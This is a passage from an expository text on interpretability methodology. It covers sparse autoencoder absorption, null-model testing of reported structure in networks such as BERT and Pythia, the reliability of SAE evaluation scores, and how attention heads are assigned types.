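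Suppose a network represents an unspecified animal by a direction *a*, a dog by *a* + *s* and a cat by *a* + *c*, where *a*, *s* and *c* have length one and are at right angles to each other. With separate latents for "animal" and "dog-specific", a dog is represented by both at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. With a merged latent pointing along *a* + *s*, the strength is the length of that vector, √2, or about 1.41. Both methods reconstruct the dog perfectly. The table compares two dictionaries of three latents each.

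| Input | Vector | Active latents, separate dictionary | Sum of strengths | Active latent, merged dictionary | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified animal | a | animal | 1 | animal | 1 |
| Dog | a + s | animal, dog-specific | 2 | dog | 1.41 |
| Cat | a + c | animal, cat-specific | 2 | cat | 1.41 |

The merged dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" latent is inactive on dogs and cats, which is called absorption. If the data contain no unspecified animals, that latent never activates and only the "dog" and "cat" latents remain, which is called splitting. Yet in this example the network itself uses the "animal" direction for every animal.

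Dorrell's general result holds even when the latents' directions are not at right angles. It uses activations that have been shifted to have a mean of zero and rescaled so that "off" is −1. For two latents, the objective can be at a minimum only when minus the cosine between their directions lies within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. For sparse, independent features, this range includes every value from −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed. But a "labrador" latent is always off when "dog" is off, so the range is the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two latents point in the same direction and are duplicates. An optimal dictionary therefore never has a latent that is active only when another one is.

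Dorrell checked this on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was. A lack of parent and child latents in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network has no hierarchy, since the objective would have removed such pairs anyway.

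Splitting also has no natural stopping point until latents correspond to individual data points. By the triangle inequality, the strengths of the latents that reconstruct a vector add up to at least the vector's length, and to more unless the latents all point the same way. A single latent aligned with the vector therefore never incurs a larger sparsity penalty than several latents do. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own latent, except for points that share a ray from the offset *b* or lie within λ of *b*. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which assumes that combinations of features are too varied for any finite dictionary to give each one its own latent. Training sets are finite, however. No practical SAE is wide enough to reach the limit, but adding latents moves it closer.

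Even a single variable can be represented by two latents. Dorrell shows that, when λ is small, a variable that is active less than half the time gets one latent, while one that is active more often gets two pointing in opposite directions. Such opposite pairs had been found in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, and they disappeared with a type of SAE that allows latents to have negative strengths.

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to an ideal solution of this objective, which a real SAE only approximates. Other penalties can behave differently. A TopK SAE limits the number of active latents but not their total strength, so it can use both "animal" and "dog-specific" without an added penalty if it has spare capacity under the limit. The recovery principle relies on this spare capacity, which would explain why the drop in recovery of parent categories disappeared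 when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents.

### The geometry each design assumes

An SAE's encoder, the part that computes the strengths, also restricts what the SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which each latent is active. In a ReLU SAE, which sets negative values to zero, and in JumpReLU, a variant with a threshold, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK SAE has pyramid-shaped regions, which suit concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents.

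To test this, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which reaches 1 when a latent is active on every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a separable cluster but never above 0.5 for one that was not separable. In a second test, five clusters filled between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a single setting had to be large enough for the highest-dimensional cluster to suit all five.

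The researchers then built an SAE called SpaDE, which gives each latent a location in activation space and activates the latents near the input. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters, as expected, because SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts and these clusters were built that way. A test on DINOv2, an image model, is more informative. On photographs from ten classes, SpaDE again had the latents that best matched single classes, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and gas pumps. But each photograph belonged to only one class, which suits latents that each cover one region, whereas a text about a dog in Paris belongs to at least two categories. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best design for every case.

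*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying choice as whether to treat concepts as directions or as points. If we double an activation vector, an SAE based on directions can represent the result as the same concept at twice the strength. With an SAE based on points, the doubled vector may be near a different point and count as a different concept. Whether an SAE has "recovered" a concept therefore depends on whether the analyst means a direction or a point.

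### Whether all bases are equally good

These arguments usually lead to pluralism, the view that the basis of a classification should be chosen to suit its purpose. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, argue that researchers can't judge a clustering method without knowing what the user wants to do with the clusters. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, adds that researchers should state their requirements and what they mean by a "true" cluster, because this openness, rather than a unique result, makes clustering scientific.

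Even so, one basis can be better than another for a given purpose. Finding every text about animals takes one latent in the table's separate dictionary and three in the merged one. With the separate dictionary, we can also remove what is specific to dogs from *a* + *s* and keep *a*, whereas removing the merged "dog" latent leaves nothing. The merged dictionary is better for describing inputs with as little total strength as possible. A dictionary of random directions would probably do badly at all three tasks.

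Hennig also accepts that reality limits the choice. Hennig considers natural kinds a human construct, but one that reflects the experience that some distinctions seem inevitable, whatever the observer wants. Pluralists can therefore agree with Peng and colleagues that one dictionary is the most economical without accepting economy as the standard. They would have a good reason to accept it if the same dictionary also gave the best predictions on new inputs and the most precise edits. In the dog example, however, the dictionary with the lowest penalty is worse for editing.

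## The view that reported structure must pass tests

PCA always returns a first component and k-means always returns *k* groups, even when the data are pure noise. Some researchers therefore treat reported structure as a statistical finding and want evidence that the same analysis would not have given an equally good result on a system with no structure to find. It makes sense to argue about whether the structure belongs to the network or to the analyst's purpose only once there is such evidence.

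### The salmon and the random network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) describe putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the scanner's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, at each of 8,064 small volumes called voxels. Sixteen voxels had p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 0.1% of the time. Across 8,064 tests, about eight voxels should pass that threshold by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25.

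*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activation vectors over each sentence and computed principal components at every layer. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (p < 0.05), and a probe trained on the same vectors predicted this better than chance.

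The correlations, like the salmon's voxels, are products of chance across many tests, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's accuracy is probably real, because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, and a word like "awful" is good evidence of a bad review. But this accuracy doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment, since a random network hasn't learned anything.

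### Four ways for a finding to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that people often lump together as "fragility":

- Estimation error is variation due to the particular sample, random seed or settings. It includes false positives from running many tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best description of the chosen kind fits the network poorly. If a network stores information in a form that isn't sparse, every sparse dictionary has this problem.
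- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible descriptions fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher can read a concept from activation vectors and reports that the network computes or uses it.

More data reduces estimation error but does little about the other three. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of them, because better statistics cannot help researchers choose between descriptions that fit equally well.

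Its remedy is for researchers to state which questions about the network a description should answer, which kinds of description they will consider, and how they will score wrong answers. After that, how well each description scores is a matter of fact. Pluralists can accept this because it leaves the choice of questions to the researcher. People who think networks have features of their own can accept it too, since they need evidence that singles out one description.

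### Null models and what they rule out

A null model is a comparison case built to lack the structure in question. The test has three steps. The analyst first runs the whole analysis on the real network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. Next, the analyst builds *B* null versions and runs exactly the same analysis on each. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

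If three out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The conclusion depends on what the null model keeps and what it destroys.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activation vectors | The link between inputs and labels | The vectors contain information about the label |
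| Random weights everywhere | The architecture, inputs and labels | Everything learned | Training contributed to the result |
| Random weights after the embeddings | The learned vector for each token | What the later layers learned | The later layers add something |
| Random rotation of the vectors | All lengths and angles | The original axes | The result depends on individual neurons |
| Partly trained network | What the network had learned by then | Later training | Later training contributed |

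The random BERT would probably pass a test with shuffled labels, because its vectors contain information about sentiment. It can't reliably outperform other random networks, because it is one itself. A random rotation is a useful null for a claim about particular neurons, but useless for an ordinary linear probe, which works just as well on the rotated vectors as on the originals. Rotation also leaves cosine similarity unchanged, so finding the same clusters after a rotation is no evidence for clusters based on that measure.

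A stricter null can change the result considerably. In trained BERT, sentiment probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. But no layer's probes did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model, although their advantage grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

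They also looked for a map of the world in Pythia-160M, a small language model, by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The learned embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing these embeddings through randomised layers lowered the figure to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the network their advantage was far larger than chance could explain. The model learns something about geography in its later layers, but much of the map is already in the embeddings.

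### Repeating the analysis

Another check is to repeat the analysis with a new random seed or new data. This shows how much the result depends on chance in training and sampling, but it can't show whether the result depends on the basis. In the example with P, Q and R, an analyst who always triples the first coordinate will group P with Q every time. To detect dependence on the basis, the analyst also has to repeat the analysis in other reasonable coordinates.

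One way to compare the groupings from repeated runs is to count the pairs of objects on which two runs agree, either because both put the pair together or because both separate it. Suppose one run divides six objects into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Both runs put 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and both separate 1 from 5, 1 from 6, 2 from 5, 2 from 6, and 3 from 4. They therefore agree on seven of the 15 pairs, or 47%.

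That may sound like partial agreement, but we need to know what chance would give. There are ten ways to divide six objects into two groups of three. One is identical to the first run's grouping and agrees with it on all 15 pairs. Each of the other nine exchanges one object from each group and agrees on seven pairs. The average is (15 + 9 × 7)/10 = 7.8. The adjusted Rand index measures how far the agreement exceeds this average, as a fraction of the most it could:

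(7 − 7.8) / (15 − 7.8) = −0.11.

The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones with the same group sizes, so these two runs agree slightly less than random groupings do on average. The minus sign means little, because with two groups of three, every grouping except the identical one scores −0.11.

A high index also does not show that the clusters are separate. If the data form one long cloud, k-means with *k* = 2 will cut it across the middle in nearly every run. The groupings from different runs will agree almost perfectly, even though there is no gap between the two clusters.

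### Testing clusters without using the data twice

Checking clusters by testing whether their means differ is circular, because the clustering method forms groups that are far apart. In simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), a standard test found a significant difference between two halves of a single group in 85% to 100% of runs. A valid test at the usual threshold would do so in at most 5%.

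*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that forming the clusters on one half of the objects and testing them on the other half also fails. Suppose all the values come from one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first half of the data suggests a boundary at 0. The analyst can assign the objects in the second half to clusters only by looking at their values. Those above 0 will average about 0.80 and those below about −0.80, so the test will find a large difference that the assignment itself created.

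Gao and colleagues instead consider only the data sets in which the method would have found the same two clusters, and calculate how often chance would produce a gap between the cluster means at least as large as the observed one. In one of their examples, the means are 4 apart, and the method would have found these clusters only if the gap was at least 2.8. Their test therefore compares 4 with chance gaps of at least 2.8, whereas a standard test compares it with chance gaps of any size.

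Their exact test assumes that the noise is normally distributed with a known spread that is equal in every direction. Chen and Gao don't need to know the spread or the correlations between measurements, but they still assume normality, which may not hold for activation vectors.

Interpretability researchers often have a simpler option, because they can measure the same objects again. They can cluster latents by their activations on one set of texts, then test whether the clusters differ on average on a second set that played no part in the clustering. If the clusters came only from noise in the first set, the difference should disappear. However, latents spread evenly along a line would also pass if they were arbitrarily split in the middle, because the two halves differ on average. Finding a gap between the clusters requires a separate test.

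### Multiverse analysis

Most studies report the result of only one series of analysis choices. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible options at each step, run every combination and report all the results. For the emotion vectors, they could test three sets of stories at five layers, with and without the neutral-text correction, which would give 30 analyses. If valence appeared in all 30 and arousal in 12, readers would know that arousal, unlike valence, depended on these choices.

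Analysts can reach very different conclusions from the same data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe an earlier project in which 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents run nearly 5,000 analyses of three data sets, and an AI auditor rejected about a third as invalid. In one data set, the remaining analyses still found effects in opposite directions. Agents encouraged to hunt for support found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that the hypothesis was implausible.

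Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, varied the choices behind a comparison of neural representations. They measured how well 27 representations of speech, including those of trained and untrained networks, preserve the arrangement of vowels. Phoneticians can measure this arrangement from the sound itself, using two resonances of the vocal tract, so the study had a reference that doesn't depend on any model. The score was the rank correlation between distances in a representation and distances in the reference. The median was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models and 0.50 for untrained networks, so 0.50 is a better baseline than zero.

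Trained models had an advantage of 0.0545 over simple spectral features. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved this advantage by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of categories made almost no difference. The choice of categories altered the comparison because it affected the scores of some representations more than others. The ranking of models was stable across the choices, but the ranking of languages was not, so a claim that models capture vowels better in one language than in another would be much weaker.

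A multiverse analysis depends on someone's list of reasonable options. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified options can hide a real effect. It also points out that AI makes it easy to generate many analyses and report only the favourable ones. Publishing the list before seeing the results would help prevent selective reporting, but people would still disagree about what belongs on the list.

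### How reliable the scores for SAEs are

Researchers often judge an SAE by automated interpretability. One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They applied four scoring methods to SAEs trained on two language models.

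Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if each latent has the same score in every run, and near 0 if the differences between latents are mostly noise. For "simulation", where the scoring model predicts a latent's activation on each token, the correlation across random draws was −0.02 for one model and −0.05 for the other. The top ten latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. In Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

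Simulation scores were much more stable when only the wording changed, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.93, so the scoring model was evidently responding to the content of the descriptions. With "fuzzing", where the scoring model judges whether marked tokens fit the description, changing the wording gave correlations of only 0.24 and 0.27. Some of the variation between collections of text may be genuine, because a latent for programming code should do badly on Wikipedia. But the ten best latents also did not match between two general collections of web text, which is harder to explain this way.

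These results make it risky to pick out individual latents by score. Comparisons of whole SAEs are less affected, because averaging over hundreds of latents removes much of the noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found this kind of stability in an audit of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95% level, about 3.9 times the standard deviation.

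| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes using 5 latents, 113 data sets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probes using 1 latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

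The last two tests remove selected latents and measure the effect on probes. In targeted probe perturbation, the removal should damage one probe and leave the others intact. The smallest difference this test can reliably detect is almost as large as the score itself.

Reseeding a test is also a less demanding check than retraining the SAE. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activation vectors. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each training seed, so a ranking based on one training run per variant would mostly reflect chance.

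A stable score can also measure the wrong thing. With 500 latents removed, scores on both removal tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal at its standard setting. Probes did better, and their scores generally rose with the share of the true structure an SAE had recovered.

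Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for a different problem in stored fuzzing tests of latents from GPT-2 small. Examples where the latent was inactive had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number used on inactive examples, reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. On new latents, a simpler rule without that number scored 0.902, and the language models scored 0.844.

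When Chen removed the difference in marks, the one language model tested scored about the same as before, so the models were not necessarily counting marks. Still, a high score on these examples is weak evidence that a description is good. Chen therefore proposes that a score should count only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and if scores from shuffled descriptions do not. The descriptions did matter in at least one setting. On more natural excerpts, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

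### The limits of testing

Even an untrained network can pass a test that uses a weak null hypothesis. For example, every layer of BERT beat random guessing at classifying sentiment, but so did an untrained network. Sparse autoencoders can also find seemingly interpretable latents in networks with random weights.

A test with a strong null can miss real structure. BERT's early and late layers contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but so do random layers that receive the same words, and the comparison measures only the difference between them. Sofroniew and colleagues thought a text-embedding model might have a valence axis similar to Claude's. If such a model were the null, Claude's axis could fail the test even though Claude would still represent valence.

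Two incompatible descriptions can also pass every test so far. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off either unit, the other still produces the right output. The descriptions "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" therefore both fit the behaviour perfectly, are equally simple, and will also fit new data.

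Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which contradicts the description in which only B matters. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the description in which only A matters, so only a description that includes both units fits both results. Adding interventions like these can only reduce the number of descriptions that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate descriptions, and researchers have found many incompatible circuits even in small networks.

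SAEs have a similar problem. Dorrell's separate and merged animal dictionaries fit equally well, but the penalty on total strength favours the merged one for any seed and any similar data. Retraining would therefore make the merged "dog" latent look well established, unless the researcher also changed the penalty.

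## Do neurons and attention heads come in types?

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the network itself, so researchers can study them without first training an SAE or choosing its penalty. But they still have to decide what counts as evidence that a neuron stands for a concept, or that two heads do the same job.

### Neurons and random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke. The top images for random directions in a layer's activation space looked just as alike. The result was similar in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. The paper concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning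 is in the space as a whole.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. They treated each of the 256 neurons in one layer as a detector that marks the 0.5% of image locations where it is most active. They compared these marks with labelled regions for 1,197 visual concepts, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered, and counted a score above 0.04 as a match. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, the number of different concepts with a match fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer still supports the same classifications, because the next layer can undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

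Both results can be right, because the top images for a direction reveal little about how it responds to other images. Suppose cats activate only neuron 1, at strengths spread evenly between 5 and 10, dogs activate only neuron 2 in the same way, and there are equally many of each. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), cats get readings from 4 to 8 and dogs from 3 to 6. Every image above 6 is a cat, so the direction looks like a cat detector from its top images. But a threshold low enough to include all the cats also includes two thirds of the dogs, and no threshold gives an overlap score above 0.6, while neuron 1 gets a perfect score of 1.

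Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images and judged them by eye. Bau and colleagues used a harder test, but a neuron scores badly on it if it detects something that isn't on their list of concepts.

### What makes an axis special

Researchers call a basis privileged when the network's operations or its training treat the axes differently from other directions. The clearest cause is a function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. ReLU's effect therefore depends on the choice of axes, so a network can use them to keep concepts separate.

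The residual stream of a transformer has no such step, but its axes can still matter because of Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam scales each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) therefore gives an update in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam's update also lies along that axis, which is (3, 1) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in both coordinate systems.

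*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures this on a small matrix-fitting task. With the same data and starting point, a general rotation changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result only by rounding error. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs did not change Adam's result.

In transformers, this dependence on the axes may explain why a few residual-stream coordinates have unusually large values. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the optimiser's role as a hypothesis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports it by showing that the outliers practically disappeared when Adam kept its running averages in a rotated basis. The original axes also seem to help training. Adam did worse in every setting where *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation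 Dependent Assumptions* (2024) rotated the whole parameter space, though the effect was smaller for ResNets, a family of image networks. An outlier coordinate is special because of its size, and none of these findings shows that it stands for a concept.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, shows how little the axes may matter for concepts in the middle of a language model. Oskin trained 12-layer models of about the size of GPT-2 small, using a variant of Adam. Two models with different random seeds held their concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated ones, even after Oskin aligned the models by their output directions. Inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network made no difference to quality either, in 25 runs with 13 different rotations. (The averages leave out failed runs, which included four of the nine ordinary ones.)

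The directions that the last layer uses to score possible next tokens did matter a great deal. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention carries between positions by 10 degrees towards these output directions. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The residual stream can therefore have special directions that are not its coordinate axes.

### One neuron, several meanings

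*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison between neurons and random directions on a language model. Among Quora questions, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events with dates, and those from novels described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron.

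Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were made up of randomly chosen sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons, apart from annotator error. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so changing the collection changes the neighbourhood. The first reason probably also explains Szegedy and colleagues' result with random directions.

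Some of the meaning did carry over between the novels and Wikipedia. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's axis. This happened for 27% of word and neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both collections, roughly twice what we would expect if the two were unrelated.

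These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's residual stream, where no function acts on each coordinate separately, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. The result is weaker evidence about neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, the layers between attention layers, because a function does act on each of those neurons separately.

### Neurons instead of SAE latents

MLP neurons can be useful without an SAE. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, fill in a missing amino acid when a stretch of the protein occurs twice. In ESM-3, keeping about 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer preserved most of the performance of the parts of the model involved in this task. The researchers also measured how well each important neuron separated the amino acids in a given group from all the others.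 Nearly all did far better than chance for at least one group, most often a single amino acid.

Pomerants and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are often interpretable without decomposition. That is reasonable for this task, but it doesn't show that neurons work as well as SAE latents, which would require comparing the two on the same layers with the same scoring. Each neuron also got the best of more than 130 labels, which makes a good match easier to find. And proteins are built from 20 amino acids, whereas a chat model has to represent so many subjects that they probably can't each have their own neuron.

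### How a head gets its type

At each position in a text, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can read. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then applies a linear map to the average and adds the result to the residual stream.

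Most types of attention head describe where the head puts its attention weight. A previous-token head puts it on the token just before the current one, and a duplicate-token head puts it on an earlier copy of the current token. An induction head puts it on the token that followed that earlier copy. If "box" followed "hat" earlier in the text, at the next "hat" an induction head puts weight on "box" and makes the model more likely to predict "box" next.

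The standard test for induction heads uses a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. A head's score is the average attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The score is continuous, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) extended existing lists for GPT-2 small by also labelling the ten highest-scoring heads as induction heads, and did the same for previous-token heads. This rule labels the top ten even if the eleventh scores almost as high. When they rescored the duplicate-token heads, a different head replaced one of the three on the original list.

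### Three types in GPT-2

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) sorts heads in GPT-2 small into 16 induction heads, 11 previous-token heads and three "membership-testing" heads, which detect whether a token has occurred before. No head belongs to more than one type, but 114 of the 144 heads belong to none.

To identify heads of the membership type, Balogh divided each head's attention weight from a repeated word to its first occurrence by its attention weight from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. The cut-off was a ratio of 3. Four heads had ratios between 51 and 146, and the next highest had 2.7, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered. A copy of the model with random weights had no such heads.

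The lack of overlap is less impressive, because the types are based on attention to different positions, and a head's attention weights from any one position add up to 1. The three membership heads put 45% to 48% of their weight on the earlier copy, which leaves little room for a high score on either of the other tests.

One of the four candidate heads later lost its label. Balogh had compared the heads to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter sometimes gives false positives, and they become more common as it fills up. The false positive rate of head L3H0 (layer 3, head 0) seemed to follow the same curve closely, but the texts with more distinct tokens had also been longer, so Balogh repeated the experiment with every text at 200 tokens. The table gives the share of new tokens that each head treated as already seen.

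| Different tokens before the test | L0H5 | L0H1 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Ordinary heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | 1.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 0.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 behaved like the ordinary heads, so Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends broadly to earlier text. It still passes the original test, with a ratio of 51, so its type depends on whether the definition includes false positives. Balogh kept L1H11's label and reports that the Bloom filter formula fits it almost perfectly. But the formula has two adjustable numbers, and three of the five measurements were at the 100% ceiling, so a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed.

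The membership type also overlaps with an older type, the duplicate-token head. Its three heads rank first, second and fourth in GPT-2 small by duplicate-token score. Balogh accepts that these heads were already known but argues that the new description is more accurate, because they respond to all kinds of repeated tokens, while earlier work had identified them from repeated names.

Balogh tested what the four original candidate heads do for the model by removing them and measuring perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Setting their outputs to zero raised perplexity by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and had almost no effect on other sentences. Replacing each output with its average raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and 13.0% on the others. The heads therefore look specialised for repetition only under the first method. Balogh prefers the second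 method because an output of zero may be unlike anything the rest of the network normally receives.

The choice of test sentences can also create a type. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small model, one head put 76% of its attention weight on the informative word. But that word always came right before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous token would score well too.

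Rivière and Trott therefore inserted phrases such as "kind of" between the two words, and also used sentences in which a verb gave the clue. The candidate heads in Pythia-14M performed poorly after these changes, while several in the larger Pythia-410M still attended to the informative word. But removing the candidates from Pythia-14M clearly impaired its ability to distinguish meanings, so heads can matter for a task without being specialised for it.

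### Clusters that follow the descriptors

Researchers can build the types into a clustering in advance through their choice of descriptors. Pomerants and colleagues first inspected attention patterns in protein models by eye and noticed heads that attend at a fixed distance, heads that attend to the matching position in the other copy of a repeat (which they call induction heads), and heads that favour certain amino acids. They then defined nine descriptors, including one for each of these patterns, and ran k-means on the 149 heads of ESM-3 that were consistently important for the task. The three clusters matched the three patterns.

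| Cluster in ESM-3 | Heads | Induction score | Fixed distance | Amino-acid bias | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance | 99 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Induction | 7 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Amino acid | 43 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The last column measures how much a head's attention changes when the researchers alter one copy of the repeat. The induction cluster is far from the other two on both this measure and the induction score, so it might well still appear without the induction descriptor. The boundary between the other two clusters looks less secure. In ESM-C, the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was highest with two clusters, but the researchers used three, partly because using two tended to merge the fixed-distance and amino-acid heads.

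They also report that every descriptor differs significantly between clusters, but they formed the clusters from the same data. Their analysis of how each group affects the model's output is better evidence. The average influence was 40.9 for induction heads, 8.5 for amino-acid heads and 2.6 for fixed-distance heads. This analysis is still not fully independent, because half of the induction score measures whether a head promotes the token it attends to.

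In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) used a descriptor that doesn't name any type of head. They studied two sizes of the image model DINOv2, which divides each picture into patches and has a special token that summarises the whole picture. For each head and each picture, they recorded the highest attention weight from this token to any patch. They grouped heads whose values rose and fell together across pictures. The descriptor doesn't record which patch had the highest weight, so two heads that focus on different objects can end up in the same group.

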